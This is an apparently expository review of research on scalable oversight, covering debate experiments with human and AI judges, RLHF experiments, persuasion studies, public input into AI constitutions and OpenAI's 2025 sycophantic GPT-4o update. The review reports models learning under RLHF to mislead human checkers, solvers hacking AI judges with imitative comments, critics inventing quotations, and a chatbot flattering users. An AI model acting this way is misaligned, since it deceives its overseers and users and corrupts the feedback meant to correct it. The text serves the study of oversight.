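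This does not establish that debate suits people better than AI judges. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. The researchers tried to remove this advantage by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief. Under those instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%, as large a gain as the average for people. But a model playing someone who doubts nuclear fusion may maintain that doubt because of its instructions, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a person with the same belief would respond.

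Panels of AI judges followed a different pattern from human juries. Neither kind of voting significantly improved their accuracy after a debate, and seven judges did no better than three. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to agree on an answer, falling from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied invented backgrounds, so the gain may not come from using different models. Still, the results fit the worry that judges who make the same errors will reinforce them.

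### What explains the mixed record?

The most obvious possible explanation for the mixed results is that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge can't see. Human judges did well in two experiments where the debaters could quote from a hidden story, and the weak language models that Kenton and colleagues used as judges also benefited from debate mainly in that setting. But Parrish and colleagues used the same kind of stories and found no benefit, so hiding information is not enough to make debate helpful. Longer exchanges, better debaters or quotations that the judge could trust might account for the difference.

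The debaters' skill affects the results, but it can't alone explain why debate helped judges more in some experiments than in others. Judges can do well without debate when the dishonest debater is weak, as in the code pilots, and a weak honest debater can lose a case that a better one would win. But the physics debates had capable people on both sides and still failed. Judges also gained less from debates by Claude Opus 4.5 than from those in Khan and colleagues' study, which used far less capable models.

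Judges' prior beliefs may limit how much debate helps. In the first debate group that Carro and colleagues ran, people who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy after reading a debate, so they were still wrong more often than right. People who began with a correct one improved from 62% to 70%. Those with a false belief had much more room to improve, and their accuracy would probably have risen even without a debate.

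Some topics also contain a fact that can settle the matter, such as a sentence in a story or, if the judge believes it, Concorde's timetable. The physics puzzles required judges to follow a chain of unfamiliar reasoning, so a liar could conceal a false claim in many more places.

Finally, the experiments used different baselines. Carro and colleagues found a benefit of 9 to 19 points, depending on the comparison, while Khan and colleagues measured their 28 points against judges who had no help. Because the experiments differ in so many ways at once, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. To find out, researchers would have to vary the factors separately, for example by running the same debates with and without verified quotations.

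### How far should these results be trusted?

An optimist can argue that debate has worked in fair tests. With skilled debaters and evidence that judges could trust, people were right more than 80% of the time about stories they had never read. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, so training might improve the method rather than undermine it. The failures have plausible remedies. Parrish and colleagues used very short exchanges, and the physics debaters won by dodging questions, which stricter rules and cross-examination can prevent. Language models are easier to cross-examine than people because a computer can save a copy of them for later questioning. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael suggests that debate may need as much investment as companies now put into RLHF before it can compete.

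A sceptic can reply that the best results depend on quotations guaranteed to be accurate, and that a judge who had read the story would not have needed the debate. Without such quotations, debate raised human judges' accuracy only from about 48% to 59% in the study by Carro and colleagues, so a model trained on these verdicts would receive the wrong signal about four times in ten. On the same questions, the larger AI judges were right 85–93% of the time before they read any debate, so people would have done far better to copy the answer of a model weaker than the debaters. Obfuscated arguments may also become more effective as AI systems become more capable. If so, the tendency for judges to do better with more skilled debaters could reverse on harder questions.

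An optimist could reply that copying works only while the AI system gives its honest opinion, and debate is meant for cases where it might not. Consultancy imitates those cases, and people who started with the right answer were far less likely to abandon it when a second debater was present. But this protection is useful for training only if it also holds against a system that is trying to win, on questions where the judge has no trusted text to consult. Testing that would require puzzles like those of Barnes and colleagues, language models as debaters, and a dishonest debater with enough skill and time to build an argument whose flaw its opponent cannot find.

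## Do human judgments hold up when a model is trained against them?

In most of the experiments so far, judges assessed answers and arguments from models that nobody had trained to convince them. Training pushes a model towards whatever wins approval, which changes the mistakes it makes. A judge who catches most of a model's mistakes before training may miss most of the new ones afterwards.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and judges approve 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 76 right ones and 2 wrong ones, so 97% of the approved answers are right. If training then makes the model's wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 60% of them, they approve 76 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Only 86% of the approved answers are now right, although the model is no less accurate. Its approval rate has risen from 78% to 88%, so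 a developer without an answer key would probably think the model had improved.

Training can increase the share of wrong answers that judges approve even if the judges get no worse. Suppose there are ten ways of writing a wrong answer, and judges always catch nine of them and always miss the tenth. A model that uses all ten equally often gets 10% of its wrong answers approved. If training makes it use the tenth way 60% of the time, judges approve 60% of its wrong answers.

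A one-off accuracy test measures how well judges handle a model's current mix of mistakes. Training against those judges favours whatever strategy wins, so a debate experiment should test whether the winning strategy is honest. A typical debater's honesty is weak evidence of that. Irving and Askell proposed letting human debaters practise and keeping those who won most often, which is one way to get closer to the winning strategy.

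Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply similar reasoning to plans to have AI agents do alignment research. They argue that if developers train the agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be mistakes that a human researcher would rarely make, such as letting the model under test see a file named "scheming_test.py". They support this with argument rather than an experiment, so they can't show how large the effect is.

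### People before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of RLHF on people's judgments. They asked people to check answers that small, now obsolete language models gave before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each of two tasks.

In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct. They could look at the story, and they saw the model's choice and argument. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

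The researchers trained the models on substitutes for these people's verdicts. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about similar stories. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in an existing set, because students in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests.

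| Task and source of reward | Change in share of answers approved | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9 points | 41% before, 48% after | 47% before, 70% after |
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6 points | 43% before, 59% after | 41% before, 65% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14 points | 31% before, 46% after | 30% before, 48% after |

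The models' accuracy barely changed. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares mistakes on the same questions.

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students tried, and the code was harder to read. In answering questions about the stories, the original model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The students spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra errors.

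None of these people had supplied the training reward, so the model had learned to exploit a substitute for their judgment, and the same tricks also worked on them. When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### Could the model have learned the truth?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind the story experiment. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The code also cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's rating, 86–88% of the excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore often could not work out the right answer, and training could teach it little except how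 to sound convincing.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, but showed both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues had told them that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help, and the published paper did not mention the restriction.

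The criticism doesn't change the finding that people approved far more wrong answers after training. It does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this, because a company would normally give its model the document it was asking about. The experiment is closer to the case that scalable oversight is meant for, in which the judge can't tell what is true. But in that case the AI system would know more than its judge, whereas in this experiment neither had the whole document.

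Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the newer model's remaining mistakes had become more convincing. A model can become more accurate overall while its mistakes become harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues also found that the code cut short about 30% of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not rerun the programming experiment.

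A more recent experiment gave the judge the whole problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models to solve school mathematics problems, using AI judges to supply the reward. Wang recorded the judges' acceptance rate in eleven of the twelve pairings of model and judge, and it rose in all eleven. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 68% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. One accepted answer correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

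Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to accept fewer wrong answers later. The best judge's acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose only from 47% to 58%, and that model's accuracy held steady. This is some reason to select human judges for skill, though the models were tiny and no people took part.

### Manipulative rhetoric in a debate

Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed juries to guard against judge hacking in debates, but Carro and colleagues tested juries only with debaters that had not been trained to exploit them. An opposing debater might also help by pointing out the manipulation.

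Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested manipulative rhetoric in 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 debates, one side tried to exploit a known bias through early framing, faulty logic, jargon or length. The researchers tested each technique on both the true side and the false side, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

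The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise have split evenly between the suspects, about 59% would choose the one whose accuser used manipulative rhetoric. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't show which technique works.

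The researchers screened the debates on six AI judges and kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one judge in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This screening probably made the effect larger than it would be for unscreened rhetoric. But training would select far more strongly than one round of screening, so a trained debater could have an even larger effect.

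The opponents also had no real chance to respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponents' rebuttals therefore answered the original argument. The result shows that rhetoric can sway a judge who reads both sides, but not that it would still do so if the opponent could object to it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), which might mean that pointing out the manipulation would help. However, the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and participants may have been more willing to find fault with the side they had rejected.

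Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so two of the stories may just have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, so participants did little better than guessing.

### Persuasion by volume

Manipulation may not require special rhetoric. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a person who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

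The debaters moved people by about 8 points on a 100-point scale and the AI systems by about 13. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's did. Without that limit, the AI's replies averaged nearly 300 words and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit.

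The number of claims each kind of persuader made predicted how much it moved people better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. The AI's effect shrank from about 13 points to 2 over the next five to ten months, but that would do little to help a developer who trains on people's immediate verdicts.

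The study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policy, which have no right answer, so it did not test whether an AI can talk people out of a correct belief. The AI also had no opponent, whereas in a debate an honest AI could produce claims just as quickly as a dishonest one. Still, the study gives a reason to distrust oversight experiments in which people play the dishonest adviser. An AI adviser would be more persuasive, and the AI in this study was only following a prompt and had not been trained against these particular people.

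### Training both sides of a debate

The best evidence that debate can withstand training comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI system replaces the human rater.) The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed the same throughout, and no people took part.

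In the comparison condition, the model acted as a solver and was rewarded for convincing the judge that its answer was correct. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic that attacked the answer. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each exchange. If the judge sided with the solver in six of those runs, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

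Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With a critic, the judge could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak without a critic was 72.6%, and a model trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

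The critic could hack the judge too. In early trials its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless there is some restriction of this kind. A word limit also removed the AI's advantage over human debaters in the persuasion experiments. However, a limit may prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

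When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, although the solver then resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues describe a less encouraging result in similar work by Wells and colleagues in 2026, where accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. They note that the model in that work could solve most of its easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how long it could reason.

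A critic also has to be able to spot errors that the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested critics with AI judges on programming and logic problems, without any training. In three of five model pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when a critic was added. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Human judges might do the same when an objection is hard to follow, and unlike AI judges, they get tired when they repeat the task thousands of times.

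### Building this pressure into a study

Wen and colleagues tested a trained model on people, but the model had no opponent. Liu and colleagues had people judge debates, but did not train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters, but only against an AI judge. A stronger test would be to train debaters and then show their arguments to people.

Researchers could train the debaters against a model of human judges and use real people for the test, as Wen and colleagues did. A cheaper way to create some of the pressure is to write many arguments for a wrong answer and show people only the one that an AI judge finds most convincing. Suppose that people would accept 10% of such arguments, and that the chances are independent. If the AI judge could always pick out an argument that people would accept, then with ten to choose from they would accept a wrong answer

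1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

or 65% of the time. A real AI judge would choose less well, so the increase would be smaller. The study should also check that the adversary got better at fooling the AI judge it trained against. If it didn't, the method may look safe only because the attack was feeble.

A study should train the model more than once, because developers collect new ratings and train again. In each round, researchers can add people's latest verdicts to the training data, retrain the model and test it again, recording accuracy and the share of wrong answers that people approve. In Kenton and colleagues' comparison condition, accuracy peaked and then fell, and a test that stopped at the peak would have missed the decline. For debates, researchers should also test earlier versions of each side against later versions of the other. If both sides improve at the same rate, each side's share of wins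 stays the same, so they can seem to have stopped improving when they haven't.

Each round needs some new judges whose verdicts were not used in training. If the model's tricks also work on them, the tricks exploit something more general than the personal weaknesses of the people it learned from. A second group of judges could return for every round, to show whether people learn to recognise the tricks. Their views might also shift towards the model's. Voudouris and colleagues point out in their workshop proposal that current methods treat human values as a fixed target, even though contact with AI may change them.

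Neither group should know which version of the model wrote an answer, and nobody should judge the same question twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of wrong answers that judges approve, the researchers would need about 200 wrong answers from each version. If the model is right 80% of the time, they would need verdicts on about 1,000 answers per version. They could use the answer key to include a larger share of wrong answers, but judges who notice that half the answers are wrong will probably be more suspicious than they would be in practice.

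## How can a method be tested when there is no agreed answer?

Researchers can't write an answer key for what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, as they can for a mathematics problem or a detective story, because people can know all the facts, think hard and still disagree. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain even if people had unlimited knowledge and time to think. They suggest that an AI system should then notice the disagreement and choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or do nothing while people deliberate further. Scoring such a system against majority opinion would only measure how closely it follows the majority.

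### Agreeing on what should not matter

People who disagree about the right answer may still agree about what should not affect it, such as the name on a job application. Irving and Askell call this a partial source of truth, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment relied on it.

A researcher could test debate this way by showing judges identical applications under different names and having some judges read a short debate first. Suppose judges working alone called back 30% of applicants with white-sounding names and 20% of the others, while judges who read debates called back 26% and 25%. Debate would have removed most of the bias, though nobody could say whether 26% is the right rate. A similar test for a chatbot would swap the political parties in a question about a violent protest.

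A judge who rejects everyone would pass the hiring test, so researchers need a second check, such as whether an extra relevant qualification improves an applicant's chances. People also have to agree on which details about an applicant are irrelevant. An employer who wants to make up for past discrimination might argue that ethnicity should count.

### Four substitutes for accuracy

These tests catch some errors, but they can't show which of two passing answers is better. To compare such answers, experimenters measure how people respond to each answer or to the procedure that produced it.

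| Measure | What a good result would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stability after reflection | The judgment was more than a first impression | People may repeat an answer to seem consistent, or a facilitator's influence may last |
| Approval across opposed groups | One side did not impose the answer on the other | A vague answer can please everyone, and small groups may go uncounted |
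| Perceived fairness | People trust the procedure | A pleasant procedure can feel fair even if it ignores what people said |
| Accepting a result one did not choose | The losing side can live with the outcome | People may be indifferent, resigned or unaware of the consequences |

Researchers should report acceptance separately for the people who opposed the chosen policy. If 70% of participants choose a policy and all of them accept it, an overall acceptance rate of 90% means that a third of those who opposed it still reject it.

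### Rules chosen by the public

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write one. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot.

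Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as reporting crimes. Polis then sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked statements by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

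group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Two statements with the same overall support can get different scores. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees with another statement but only 60% of the smaller group does, its overall support is also 86%, but it scores 0.60. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

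*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula gives some protection to a minority that forms its own opinion group, but much less to a smaller minority. If 5% of all participants reject a statement, all of them in the smaller opinion group, and everyone else agrees, the statement would score 0.86 and pass easily.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic used for its Claude models. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on adapting to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

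The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Raters also found them about equally helpful. The ratings for harm differed slightly, equivalent to one model winning 53% of comparisons, but this score appears as "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model did better. The public's model showed less bias on all nine kinds of social stereotype tested. However, the test's questions don't contain enough information for a fair answer, so a model trained to be impartial may have done well by declining to guess.

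The models also behaved differently in ways that fit their constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific consensus and the other declined to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate whether such models follow a given principle.

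The evaluation also did not measure whether the people who had voted approved of the result. Paid raters judged how helpful and harmful the models were. The researchers could have shown the original participants unlabelled answers from both models and asked which better followed the principles they had supported. If both opinion groups chose the answers from the public's model, that would be much better evidence that the process had worked.

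### From slogans to reasons

People can agree on a principle because it is too vague to settle anything. For example, supporters and opponents of abortion could both endorse the Polis statement that the AI should always do the right thing. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking people to discuss specific chatbot answers.

The researchers recruited 44 Americans from four groups with a history of marginalisation: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Experts listed the kinds of abuse that each group encounters online, and a language model used those themes to write conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers picked borderline examples, and participants rated how appropriate each one was and explained why. Participants then discussed the examples for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, in eight focus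 groups, two for each community. The researchers turned the discussions into rules, asked experts on the communities to review them, and compared them with three sets of rules written by AI developers.

Bergman and colleagues conclude that discussing a model's answers can bring out people's underlying views about how it should behave. Even a single participant's comment can reveal a harm that developers have missed. But these discussions can't be used to estimate how common a view is, because the sample is small and the researchers deliberately chose whom to include. All the examples also involved potentially harmful speech, so the resulting rules give little information about what else these communities might want from a chatbot.

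*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) tried to collect reasons from a larger sample. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman recruited 500 Americans to match the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions, about abortion, a child who refuses to do homework, or the weapons used by rioters at the US Capitol in January 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked what mattered to them when they made similar choices in their own lives. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about the concern behind it. It summarised each person's reply on a "values card", such as one about helping someone find people with more life experience.

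GPT-4 also wrote short stories about a person moving from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows. The whole process took participants a median of 15 minutes.

About 89% of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The process scored higher than two Polis exercises with similar samples on every question about legitimacy.

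The ratings are high, but people may accept a values card because it is well written, just as people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment usually accepted a swapped answer as their own. Klingefjord and colleagues could test for this by occasionally showing participants someone else's card. They acknowledge that a convincing story from GPT-4 might sway people's judgments of wisdom. They could check this by having GPT-4 write each story in both directions. If people thought the character became wiser either way, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

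Participants were also about as likely to endorse a value collected for a different question (38.3%) as one collected for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues think this shows that the values apply to new situations. It might also mean that some cards are nearly as vague as the slogans they replaced. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants approved the graph without seeing what advice a chatbot trained on it would give.

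### Statements for a divided group

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could write a statement that people with different views would endorse. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In total, 5,734 British residents took part in the experiments, most recruited through a crowdsourcing platform.

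In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose the best drafts. Participants ranked these drafts, criticised the winner, and then ranked versions revised in light of their criticisms.

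In one experiment, researchers gave one person in each group some training as a mediator and offered them a bonus for every statement they wrote that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the majority side minus the percentage on the other side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to this happening in one of every five discussions.

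A control group of 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Learning what others think was therefore not enough to increase agreement. But the control group didn't hold a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the machine works better than an ordinary discussion. Groups converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than the AI.

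Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, written after the minority had been able to object.

The study provides little evidence on whether any shifts in opinion lasted, because participants reported their positions immediately before and after each session. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change in opinion AI systems produced disappeared within months.

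*Habermolt* (2026) takes the idea further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to save participants the time of reading and replying as a discussion develops. This would make people's acceptance of the result harder to interpret, since they could accept it without having considered any of the arguments.

### The voting rule can decide the winner

The Habermas Machine, Polis and the moral graph each use a different rule to turn many people's views into one result. The choice of rule matters even when everyone's preferences are clear and fixed. Suppose three groups rank three policies for how a chatbot should respond to questions about abortion: refuse to discuss the subject, set out both sides, or give a recommendation.

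| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of people | Refuse | Both sides | Recommend |
| 35% of people | Recommend | Both sides | Refuse |
| 25% of people | Both sides | Recommend | Refuse |

Under plurality voting, where only first choices count, "refuse" wins with 40%. Pairwise majority compares the policies two at a time. "Both sides" wins, despite having the fewest first choices, because it beats "refuse" by 60% to 40% and "recommend" by 65% to 35%. In a run-off, "both sides" drops out and its supporters switch to "recommend", which then beats "refuse" by 60% to 40%.

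Pairwise majority voting doesn't always produce a winner. If three equal groups ranked policies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop of this kind in their moral graph.

In their data, the choice of rule also affected a value's rank. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion. As more people took part, its rank rose when the researchers used PageRank, which gives more weight to arrows from values that are themselves highly ranked, but fell slightly when they counted direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that PageRank brings out expertise, but it is a single example, and someone who preferred one person, one vote could object to the result.

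The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In a 2026 follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. They note that developers could change the rule to give minorities more influence. They also warn that the system may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes.

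### Do people find agreement or get talked into it?

Supporters of deliberation think that people's judgments after a good discussion are a better target for AI training than their first answers, which they may have formed on the spot. Discussion gives people reasons they hadn't considered and a chance to notice when a principle they like has unwelcome results. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study only submitted statements and voted, and the researchers think deliberation might have produced a more reflective public voice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also argues that public deliberation gives a model's constitution legitimacy, because the constitution then reflects more than the judgment of a small engineering team.

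Critics reply that the organisers may have produced the agreement themselves. Facilitators often encourage participants to agree. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* analysed discussions about whether young people should be able to consent by themselves to HIV prevention trials. Of 242 remarks that facilitators made about compromise or consensus, 149 encouraged it and 93 discouraged it.

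The philosophical objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that a system optimised for consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, in which deliberation does not aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. This answer is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it doesn't explain why participants' own positions also moved closer together.

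Agreement among participants can also depend on who chooses to take part. If people who are sceptical of AI stay away, approval among those who do take part will overstate how acceptable the method is to everyone else. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They didn't see any AI-written statements, though, and might have changed their minds after trying the system.

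The best evidence that people were responding to arguments comes from an online citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held with 200 people, recruited to match the British population. Over three weekly sessions, all the groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. If people had only been conforming to their own group, groups that began with opposite majorities should have moved in opposite directions.

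However, every group had the same mediator, so a slant shared across the mediator's statements could also have moved all the groups the same way. Tessler and colleagues looked for this and found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction in which its members moved (p = 0.15), though with only 200 participants, this result doesn't rule out a link.

### A test that could separate the two explanations

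A better test would vary the mediator and the framing while keeping the facts the same. Researchers could randomly assign people to think alone, to deliberate with a mediator who seeks common ground, or to deliberate with one who draws out disagreements. In each group, half the participants would read a briefing that gave the case for a policy first, and half would read the same material with the case against the policy first. The researchers would record everyone's views before the experiment, immediately afterwards and six months later.

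Suppose support for the policy starts at 40% and rises to 45% among people who think alone. If deliberation helps people work out what they believe, support might reach about 60% with either mediator and either briefing, and stay there. If the mediator or the framing is responsible, the final figure should depend on which mediator or briefing people had. Support might be 60% when the case for the policy came first, for example, and 45% when it came second. A change that appeared in every condition but had vanished six months later would suggest that people had gone along with the discussion without being convinced.

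The experiment would have to be large because people in the same group influence each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support, researchers would need about 390 independent people in each condition. If group membership accounted for 20% of the variation in final opinions, they would need about 700 people in each condition, or 140 groups of five. They would also have to record the initial views of people who declined to take part, since random assignment can't correct for sceptics who never joined.

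## What do field trials add?

Tessler and colleagues followed their citizens' assembly for three weeks, but they chose the questions and ran the sessions. In a field trial, people use an AI system for their own purposes, and each person gets a randomly chosen version of it. Companies often run small trials of this kind, called A/B tests.

People in a field trial can have more at stake than a laboratory can reproduce. A tenant who believes bad legal advice might lose a flat, while a participant in an experiment loses a bonus at most. People in the field also return to a chatbot hundreds of times, so they can learn its weaknesses, tire of its manner or come to depend on it. Field trials can also capture some effects that take too long to appear in a laboratory, such as a student failing an exam months after she started letting a chatbot do her homework.

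Researchers have much less control in a field trial than in a laboratory experiment. Users ask whatever they like, switch to a rival product or stop altogether, and researchers have no list of correct answers to their questions. METR could time its software developers, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no equivalent measure. Experts can instead check a random sample of answers. If one version is wrong 10% of the time and another 16%, they would need to check about 490 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to read private conversations, which users may not have agreed to.

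### How OpenAI released a flattering model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

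Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of tasks, generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

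The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

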